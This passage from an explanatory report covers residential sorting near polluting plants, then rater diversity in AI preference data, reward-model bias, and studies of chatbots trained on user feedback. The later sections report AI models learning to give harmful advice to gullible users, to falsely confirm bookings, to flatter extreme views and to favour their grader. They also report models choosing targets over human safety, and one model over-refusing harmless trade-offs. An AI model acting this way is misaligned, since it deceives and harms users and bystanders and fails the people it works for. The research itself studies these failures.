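County data also miss moves between neighborhoods, and even neighborhood totals can hide them. Suppose a district near a factory starts with 500 white and 500 Hispanic households, and ten years later has 450 and 550. Perhaps 50 white households left and 50 Hispanic households arrived. Or perhaps 300 white households left and 250 arrived, while 250 Hispanic households left and 300 arrived. Both cases produce the same totals, so the totals are little help in working out who was avoiding the factory. Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2015), in *White Flight and Coming to the Nuisance*, argue that the usual comparisons of neighborhood totals cannot identify moves that people make because of pollution.

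Their working paper, *Meeting Urban Housing Needs* (2012), tries two alternatives in Los Angeles County, using the locations of plants that must report their toxic releases to the federal government. One adds assumptions about how households choose where to live, to estimate their responses to pollution from neighborhood totals. The other follows individual homebuyers and compares the pollution near their old and new homes. In both, white residents were more likely than others, particularly Hispanic residents, to leave polluted areas. The homebuyer data also showed that white buyers were less likely to move into such areas. A traditional analysis found no consistent evidence of these moves.

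If those patterns lasted, minority residents would become more concentrated near the plants even if companies had chosen every site without regard to who lived there. The homebuyer data leave out renters, who may move for different reasons. But Mohai and Saha cite a national study by Pais and colleagues that followed individual households and found a similar pattern. White households often moved to progressively cleaner tracts, while Black households often moved to more polluted ones. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for income and other socioeconomic characteristics. Housing discrimination may be part of the reason.

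These findings are compatible with disparate siting. A company may put a waste plant in a poor neighborhood, and the remaining white residents may then leave faster than their neighbors. Both processes probably contribute to the disparities, in proportions that vary by place, period and type of facility.

### Resistance as a cause of disparate siting

Hazardous waste companies tended to build near minority residents in the 1970s and 1980s, at least by the 3 km measure. It is less clear whether they did so because they expected less resistance. Neither Mohai and Saha nor Clay and colleagues measured how ready residents were to organize. They inferred the role of opposition from patterns in race, jobs and timing that have other explanations.

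Zoning also affects where companies can put facilities. In the early 20th century, officials in many US cities placed industrial zones in or next to minority neighborhoods. A company that now picks a lot with the right zoning may repeat that pattern without considering race or protest. Data on property values and residents' occupations don't fully account for zoning, because they don't show which lots a company could legally use.

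The effects of race and resistance on siting are also hard to separate because a company may treat race as a sign of weak opposition. The association between race and siting would then partly reflect expected resistance, and controlling for race would make resistance look less important than it was. Conversely, if officials ignored Black residents' objections out of prejudice, those residents would be easier to overrule, however well they organized.

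A Los Angeles study by Pastor and colleagues, described in Mohai and Saha's review, found that hazardous waste facilities tended to go to areas where few residents owned their homes and areas where one minority group was replacing another, even if the total minority share stayed the same. This turnover may have mattered because neighbors who have just arrived are less likely to have an association or experienced leaders to organize resistance. A general preference for minority neighborhoods would not explain why it mattered. But areas with many renters and rapid turnover may also have cheaper land.

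The Los Angeles results add some support to the evidence from voter turnout and from Japan that expected resistance affects siting. But there is no good estimate of how much resistance matters compared with land prices, industrial location and earlier discrimination. To estimate this, researchers would need lists of the sites that companies seriously considered, the costs of each, and a measure of how well organized the neighbors were before any proposal became public. They could then compare the chosen sites with equally suitable ones the companies rejected.

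## Who is missing among the people who rate AI systems

Outsiders have nothing like a census to show who gave most of the ratings that train AI systems, whereas researchers who study landfills can use one to find out who lived nearby. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that little is known about who annotates most preference datasets, the collections of human choices between AI answers that developers use to train reward models. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that developers control who gives feedback and often don't document who those people are.

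A coverage gap is a difference between the people an AI system affects and the people whose ratings train it. Some groups are absent from the pool of raters, and others are included but outvoted. Even a perfectly representative sample of users would leave out non-users.

### Who is in the public datasets

Some public datasets describe their raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. HH is an early dataset from Anthropic. PRISM, from 2024, contains people's scores for answers in their own conversations with chatbots, along with a survey about each person. At Meta, Zhang and colleagues collected the third dataset, Community Alignment, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

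| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons between answers | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, in all five countries |

On average, each HH rater supplied nearly 1,500 comparisons, so a few people's tastes could have had a large effect on a model trained on those comparisons. Community Alignment is much broader, but it has no raters living in Africa, China or the Middle East. Zhang and colleagues call its subsets "balanced" instead of "representative" because they did not match them to the population by education or region.

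Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and demographic traits such as age and gender. Only 8 of 1,062 candidate records qualified. Eight is a small number, but the fraction makes the field look worse than it is, because the candidates came from citations and keyword searches and many may not have been rating datasets.

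| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Raters per item | Where raters lived or came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 32 | Residents of the UK and US |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 3 | 10 or more countries |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1,300 | 1 | 10 or more countries |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 52 | US, India |
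| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 18 | 10 or more countries |
| D3 | Offensive text | 4,300 | 30 | 10 or more countries |
| CREHate | Toxic text | 1,000 | 26 | Five countries |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,400 | 742 | Eight countries |

A dataset can list many countries even when most of its raters come from similar ones. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters belonged to one cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history. All eight datasets record age and gender, and six record ethnicity, but only D3 records socioeconomic status. The datasets therefore provide little evidence about whether poor people rate AI systems differently, as poor neighborhoods sometimes report potholes differently.

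The missing cultures affect the labels. After accounting for demographics, Saakyan and colleagues found that a rater's cultural zone still helped predict safety ratings in six of the datasets. They estimate that a pool chosen without regard to culture would likely mark about 10% of items safe even though people with some combination of cultural values would consider them unsafe. They also found that language models could not reliably stand in for the missing raters, but could help identify the items that most needed a wider range of human raters.

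Companies disclose less about the raters behind their products. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta hired the Community Alignment annotators through a data-labeling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. This is unusually detailed, but it covers a dataset released for research, so outsiders can't tell from it who rated the answers used to train Meta's commercial models. To work out who was missing from that group, they would need to know the raters' countries, languages and backgrounds, how the company combined their judgments, and whose ratings it discarded.

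### Answers that nobody offers

Even well-chosen raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, a total of 15,000 people. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as advice on coping with a loss. Some answers were written to reflect traditional values and others secular ones. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

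Developers usually sample a model several times to produce the answers that raters compare. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers contained at least one that leaned toward traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge to label answers according to each of four kinds of values, then tuned models on the labels. When they used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the tuned models beat the untuned ones on the chosen values only about as often as chance. When they used a more varied set of answers, the tuned models won about 70 to 90% of the time. A religious rater in the PRISM pool may therefore have almost no effect on a model, because none of the answers offered was one that person would have wanted.

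### Raters whom the majority outvotes

Suppose one rater in five would notice a harm in some answer, and a developer labels the answer by majority vote. If the raters are chosen at random, a majority objects about 10% of the time with three raters and 2% of the time with nine. Hiring more raters makes the label a more reliable record of what most people think, so the minority's objection is less likely to appear in it.

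Keeping every judgment helps, but strong optimization can undo the benefit. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model fitted to all their choices scores A about 1.39 points higher. Under the exponential formula for RLHF given earlier, a language model that initially gave the two answers equally often would give A 80% of the time at $k = 1$ and 98% at $k = 3$.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these choices matter. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then tuned seven models on the ratings. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than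 training on the majority's label, though some of that advantage may come from having about three times as many labels to train on.

The researchers also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on ratings from women, liberals and white participants scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from men, conservatives and Black participants, respectively. Who rates the answers can therefore change a model's behavior, even when everyone rates the same ones. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, so a few raters from a group may represent it poorly.

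### People whom no pool of users includes

In PRISM, participants rate only their own conversations. Recruiting more tenants would therefore add ratings of the answers to their own questions, but not of the advice their landlords received.

Independent raters can do somewhat better, because they may imagine being in the other person's place. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two actions was preferable in invented dilemmas. In one, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team asks whether to admit it. The raters said, with 90% agreement, that the manager should hide the fear. Some of them had probably worked under a worried manager and could consider the team's side. But the question came from the manager, and a team member who needed to start looking for another job might have answered differently.

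The raters here could judge only the situation described in the conversation, so they could not have judged an effect it left out, such as harm to an employee whom the manager never mentioned. Adding raters from more countries would not solve this. A developer would have to ask the affected people directly, measure what happened to them, or find an advocate for them.

### A dialect that reward models score less accurately

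Mire and colleagues studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher.

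All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the translated items. Their accuracy ranged from 70 to 89% on the originals and fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the translations. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One item asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher in the mainstream English version, but scored an answer supplying the PIN higher in the translation. That error puts the partner at risk, who may not be a user.

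In a second test, every model scored the original answers higher than their machine translations into African American Language, often by a wide margin. The results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated themselves. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher on average, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which are an unusual input for a reward model. Speakers of the dialect had rated the translation method's output as only moderately natural, so some of the low scores in the machine-translation test may reflect stilted writing.

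The accuracy test also assumes that a speaker of the dialect would choose the same answer as the original raters. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models and think this may partly explain the errors. They did not know the raters' backgrounds, so they could not test whether recruiting more Black raters would help. Even a dataset with many Black raters could contain almost no text in the dialect.

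### Whose opinions earn higher scores

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with American survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The surveys covered 493 questions on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer and converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, so that they could be compared with the shares of people who chose each answer. For questions whose answers form a scale, a group's alignment with the model is

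$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ is the number of possible answers and $W_q$ is the distance between the two sets of shares, counting how many steps along the scale each share would have to move. A perfect match scores 1.

Alignment depended mainly on the model, but the groups ranked similarly across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups included Southerners, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000, which a simple theory of privilege would not predict. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

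This measure has a weakness that may explain part of the ranking. Suppose a reward model favors none of four answers and gives each a share of 25%. A group that is evenly divided would have an alignment of 1, while a group that split 70, 20, 10 and 0% would have 0.63. Groups with divided opinions can therefore seem well represented even when the model has learned nothing about their views. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

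### Gaps in agreement across nine traits

Li and colleagues used PRISM to measure how often reward models agree with human raters. They split each participant's ranking of answers into pairs and counted how often a model put each pair in the same order as the participant. For each trait, they then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's. The table gives the range of these gaps across nine reward models.

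| Trait | Smallest gap, in percentage points | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The gaps for different traits are not directly comparable, because a trait with more groups has more chances of an extreme result. If a model agreed equally with everyone and each group's measured rate had a sampling error of 2 points, the expected gap would be about 3 points with three groups and 6 with ten. This could explain part of the large gap for religion. But the differences by religion and by location were statistically significant for eight of the nine models, so chance is unlikely to explain them entirely.

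Differences in conversation topic are harder to rule out as an explanation. PRISM participants rated their own conversations, so a model may agree less with one group because its members asked harder or more controversial questions.

In a second test, Li and colleagues asked language models to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then had a reward model score the answers. Nonreligious viewpoints scored higher than those of any religious group, and white and American viewpoints scored higher than Indigenous and Latin American ones. Language models wrote these answers, however, so the reward model may have given low scores to caricatures of some groups rather than to their actual views.

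Li and colleagues also tried to fix this by further training two reward models to score the different groups' viewpoints more equally. In one, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the model's score on a standard safety test fell from 92.7 to 87.5. Non-users may depend on the safety reward, so reducing the gap between groups of users could leave non-users less protected.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a current reward model gives the same answer a higher score when the prompt describes a white person or a man. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) also found significant group differences in eight leading reward models, although the two best performers were fairer than the rest. None of this work shows that the raters caused the differences.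 Another possible source is the text a model learned from before it was trained on ratings, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues. Recruiting a wider range of raters would not remove that source.

### When different groups give similar answers

A narrow pool of raters loses little if different groups judge alike, and Taubenfeld and colleagues' study offers some evidence that they mostly do. Its 550 raters judged 2,262 dilemmas, with ten raters for each, and the researchers counted how often each group chose the action that displayed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Americans, people from England and everyone else each chose it 42% of the time. Age made slightly more difference, with 47% for raters under 35 and 41 or 42% for older groups.

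These averages over many dilemmas can hide disagreement. If young raters chose the empathetic action in one half of the dilemmas and older raters chose it in the other half, both groups would have a rate of 50% while disagreeing on every dilemma. The study also gives no breakdown by race or income, and 93% of the ratings came from the United States and England. It had too few raters from elsewhere to test Saakyan and colleagues' finding on culture, so it does not contradict that finding.

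Other evidence also suggests that broad categories are weak predictors of individual raters' judgments. In Saakyan and colleagues' data, demographics and cultural zone each explained an average of about 5% of the differences between raters. A developer who filled quotas for age, gender and country could still miss most of the variation in what people consider harmful. But group differences that are small on average can matter for particular answers, and this is likely when a harm affects one group.

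### Ratings without a stable preference behind them

A more basic objection is that some ratings do not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from what the wording brought to mind. If ratings of AI answers are like this, a wider pool of raters may add noise instead of the missing information.

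When one person rated two very similar items, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 20% of the pairs found in PRISM. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In 44 of the PRISM cases the two items were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these involved no real preference and 14 a preference formed on the spot. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. They picked these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions describe kinds of inconsistency, not how many ratings in general reflect no real preference. Also, few people would have a view about a greeting, whereas many rating tasks compare a plainly better answer with a worse one.

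In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable ratings make content look safer than it is. A simpler explanation may be that filtering for consistency partly selects the harshest raters, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The analysis of similar requests also used only 100 raters and seven pairs.

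Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person. This weakens the case that a broader pool would fully solve the problem, but the gaps in the pool can still do harm. An office worker asked to imagine an unheated apartment may well invent an opinion, while a tenant who has spent a week in one probably has a firm view. Developers may therefore do better to recruit people by their experience of the harm than by age or ethnicity, although these studies did not test that.

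### Why a gap in ratings is not evidence of displacement

Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 10% of its conversations with each of two groups, and only the first group rates it. After training, the rate falls to 4% for the first group. If it stays at 10% for the second, that group has been neglected. If it rises to 13% because the changes that pleased the first group made the chatbot worse for the second, training has displaced harm onto them. An audit of the finished chatbot would find a gap between the groups in both cases.

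The reward model studies are audits of this kind. A 4-point drop in accuracy on African American Language could mean that training improved the scoring of mainstream English and left the dialect behind, which would be neglect. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which preference training improved language models more for some locations than for others, and that could also be neglect. Detecting displacement would require the kind of retraining experiment described earlier.

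Ali and colleagues came closer to testing how leaving people out affects them, because they retrained models on ratings from different groups. The resulting models differed, but the researchers measured the toxicity and emotional awareness of the answers, not how the people left out of each group fared. Even that experiment would be hard to run for non-users, since nobody has collected their ratings.

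## What AI systems trained on unequal feedback have been shown to do

Researchers can simulate the people who give ratings to study how training affects different groups without harming anyone. They decide what each group will reward, then see what a chatbot learns. Williams and colleagues did this in the 2024 experiments that produced the false booking confirmations and the bad advice for gullible users.

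The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already been trained for safety. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users for one or two turns, and another language model decided how those users would rate its answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot to imitate the conversations with especially good ratings and avoid those with especially bad ones, repeating the process until the ratings stopped improving. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it does not need two answers to the same prompt.

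The simulations covered four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful temptation | Encouraging gullible users and giving others sound advice | To encourage only the gullible users | Targeting |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip | Silencing |
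| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leading the user to try it and enjoy it at first | To leave out the drawbacks | Silencing |
| Political questions | Agreeing | To agree even with extreme views | Silencing, loosely |

In the smoking case, the chatbot helps cause the harm as well as silencing the complaint. The user is content when rating the chatbot because the damage comes long afterward. The political case fits least well because, although a user who hears only agreement has nothing to dislike, it is less clear what harm goes unreported. None of the four cases is displacement, since no simulated user was harmed to benefit another.

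The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. This is surprising because the original chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, and new behavior could arise during training only through random variation in its answers.

### How the chatbot singled out a small group

At first, every user in the therapy simulation rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage everyone. Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sound advice instead. Even when only 2% were gullible and still rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the rest sound advice. In one demonstration, it gave opposite advice to two people whose descriptions were almost identical except for their character. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even when the descriptions did not reveal who was gullible, so any consistent difference between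 the groups may be enough.

Being a small minority does not protect these users. Suppose encouragement earns one point from a gullible user and loses one from anyone else, and sound advice does the reverse. If 2% of users are gullible, giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96 points, while tailoring the advice earns 1. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from conversations with gullible users, where encouragement turns a loss of one point into a gain of one. Once the chatbot can tell the groups apart, the ratings of the other 98% don't affect which advice earns the most points from the 2%.

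The result would be different for users who never rate anything. Neither good nor bad advice to them would be rewarded, so training would not push the system toward giving them worse advice. As the depot example showed, silent people are at risk when treating them badly helps someone whose ratings count, but nobody in the therapy simulation gains when a gullible user gets bad advice. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that feedback training can produce targeting, but weaker evidence that it will target people because they are quiet.

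Targeting was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests do not include the cues that triggered the bad advice.

Williams and colleagues also took a version of the model trained with 10% gullible users and had it write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although the training had not rewarded any written reasoning. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but an investigator looking there for an admission that gullible users are easier to please would seldom have found one.

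### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. One was to mix examples from existing safety datasets, including HH, into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy simulation. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

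The other approach was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, review each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and rejected conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking simulation, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the reservation, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Both behaviors silenced complaints, but users would have discovered the lie sooner.

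The filters failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, the reviewing model identified most harmful answers, but the chatbot learned from the borderline cases that remained and then produced answers the filter would have rejected. In the other two simulations, the reviewing model missed many harmful answers. Both failures would also be a problem for people outside the conversation. A reviewer can reject advice to take drugs by reading it, but a polite letter that gives a false account of a tenant's behavior may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the tenant.

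### Whether newer models behave similarly

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, published a year later, used a comparable therapy setting and varied the proportion of biased users, but it also trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B. All of these models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. The experiments show what this kind of feedback rewards, but not how often current products behave this way. A more capable model might be better at noticing who is easy to please, but its safety training might also be harder to undo.

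Another limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic, but argue that the therapy result would hold even if only a small minority of real users resembled the gullible simulated ones. They expect paid annotators to be harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A chatbot that stores a user's earlier conversations has a great deal of information about that user.

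Experiments on a much stronger model provide evidence that training can increase the influence of whatever scores it. Højmark and colleagues, who ran the experiment on broken promises described earlier, also studied choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. They again gave two copies of OpenAI's o3 opposite sets of invented documents. This time the documents set the grader's preferred style against the style favored by programmers who use AI or OpenAI's leadership, or set by a fictional European law.

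Across four versions from the same training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other parties. Its choices changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about. The shift toward the grader was clear on average across 14 sets of coding tasks but weak or uncertain on some of them.

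The same method gave larger differences in two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat by exploiting flaws in their tests. Changing the grader's supposed preference for a list style changed how often gpt-oss-120b used that style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 to 15 points.

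A model like this could treat people differently depending on whether it believed their ratings counted, even in situations that never came up in training. For example, if it read that a company had stopped processing complaints from one country, it might start giving people there worse service. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. Their grader was an automated scorer of computer code, and the versions of o3 they used had no safety training, so the model OpenAI released may have behaved differently.

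### When training makes a harmful answer more common

These experiments show that feedback can reward harmful behavior, but a developer would want to know before training whether a particular behavior is likely to spread. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition for this from the exponential formula given earlier, where $g(x)$ is the reward for an answer and $k$ is the strength of the optimization.

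Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers agree with a user's false belief before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{k g(x)}$ over those answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest. Training then changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement with false beliefs becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. When optimization is weak, this condition amounts to the agreeing answers earning a higher average reward than the others.

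Suppose 20% of answers agree with a false belief, and each scores one point higher than the answers that don't. At $k = 1$, the share that agree rises to 40%.

Strong optimization can make a type of answer more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4. The agreeing answers average only 0.4, and weak training ($k = 0.25$) reduces their share slightly, from 20% to 19%. Stronger training ($k = 1$) raises their share to 37%, because a few of them score so highly. A developer who compared only the averages would expect agreement to keep falling.

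Shapira and colleagues trace the higher reward for agreement to the raters. If raters tend to prefer answers that support what a user already believes, a reward model trained on their choices will learn the same preference. Higher rewards for agreement were common in the experiments, and they changed the model's behavior in every configuration tested. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from becoming more common during training.

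The formula holds for any behavior that someone can label as present or absent, including harm to a person outside the conversation. A developer could therefore sample answers from a chatbot before training, have informed people mark those that would harm someone other than the user, and compare the rewards of the marked and unmarked answers. If the harmful answers scored higher, further training would probably make them more common. This test would be much cheaper than retraining the chatbot, but it depends on the labelers recognizing harm that the original raters may have missed.

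### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on user reactions

Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether users of Meta's AI characters would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions agreed fairly well with the annotators' preferences, but the researchers concluded that they should not be used directly as rewards because a chatbot could exploit the classifiers' biases.

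Part of the problem was when users gave feedback. They seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the classifiers favored long answers over questions that would have helped the user. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, which trained the classifiers to favor flattery. In addition, the classifiers gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

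Another bias resembles unequal reporting rates. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem when copying is used as a signal. Users often copy a factual answer that satisfies them but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, whether they liked it or not. A chatbot trained on such signals might raise its reward by steering people toward the conversations that draw the most reactions.

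A reward model trained on user traffic to predict approval rated replies from the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot higher about 71% of the time, but engagement fell when real users tried that version. Nie and colleagues then treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. They kept the thumbs-up and continuation classifiers only to help choose which sample answers the chatbot should learn from.

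This safeguard protects users better than non-users. If a new version annoys the people who talk to it, they will probably talk to it less, and the company will notice. But a character that encouraged a user to neglect a child might increase engagement.

The same report describes a gap that Meta found and largely closed. Its chatbot often answered Hindi messages in English, and the reward model was biased toward those English replies. The developers added training examples based on failures in real conversations and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. However, the Hindi speakers were already users, so the company had logs of their conversations, and no such logs exist for the people those users talk about.

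### Bystanders in a small grid world

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to someone who has no say in an AI assistant's training. In a simple simulation, a user and a bystander each walk toward goals on a 5-by-5 grid, where walls and boxes block their way. Whenever one of them reaches a goal, a new one appears. The assistant learns to move the boxes to help the user, and its reward does not depend on the bystander.

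The researchers measured how much control the bystander had over its own future, which they call empowerment. For a bystander in state $s$, it is

$$E(s) = I(A_{0:2};\, S_3 \mid S_0 = s),$$

the mutual information between its next three actions and the state that follows them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Someone who can step in four directions, each equally likely and each leading to a different square, has 2 bits of control over a single step. Someone walled into a corner has none, because every attempted move ends in the same place.

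They compared rewarding the assistant for the user's empowerment with rewarding it for inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it. They also gave the assistant four levels of ability and generated 100 random layouts for each level. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
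|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. When the reward was the user's empowerment, an assistant that could move any box reduced the bystander's control less often than one that could only push and pull adjacent boxes. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. The least capable assistant sometimes pushed a box toward the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

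The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two rewards. The assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user, perhaps because its movements interfered with reaching the goal. The assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, because the calculation of empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The bystander had no influence on either reward, so leaving people out of an objective does not by itself determine how badly they fare.

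These percentages are hard to interpret because they compare the trained assistant with a random one. In some layouts the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so these layouts count as a loss for the bystander, though compared with having no assistant they are cases of neglect. The comparison could also understate harm, because a random assistant with the power to freeze will use it at random. This lowers the standard that the trained assistant has to meet and may explain part of the fall to 27%.

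Yang and colleagues then tried a reward that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Among 106 layouts in which the user-only reward had reduced the bystander's control, the combined reward increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Because the researchers changed only whether the bystander counted, this supports the causal part of the displacement argument, at least in a tiny world. But the combined reward measures the bystander's control directly, whereas a complaint signal would register a loss only if the bystander noticed it and objected.

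### Choosing between a target and people's safety

The grid assistant has no concept that freezing someone might be wrong. Developers train language models on a great deal of text about harm and train them to avoid causing it, so these models might protect a silent person even when their instructions reward them for not doing so. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they would.

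Each scenario puts a language model in charge of something, such as a farm, and gives it a target to meet. In 1,428 scenarios, the model must choose between an option that meets the target but harms people and a safe option that misses it. On the farm, the harmful option causes minor injuries among the workers. In a matching set of 1,012 scenarios, the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would meet the target.

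| Model | Chose not to harm people | Met the target at the cost of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% |

The scores show how much the models differed, but they are a poor guide to current behavior because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and developers have since replaced most of them. Models mostly agreed with human judges when asked directly which option was more harmful, so those that chose the harmful option had not misunderstood it. Adding a sentence stressing the target's importance lowered some models' scores for avoiding harm by more than ten percentage points.

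The models that were most careful not to harm people often avoided other kinds of damage too. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never harmed people, but it also refused to damage furniture in most cases where doing so was clearly worthwhile. It may have been avoiding any option described as harmful. This would protect people who cannot object only if the description mentioned the harm to them, and a program choosing truck routes from a list of complaints would have no such description.

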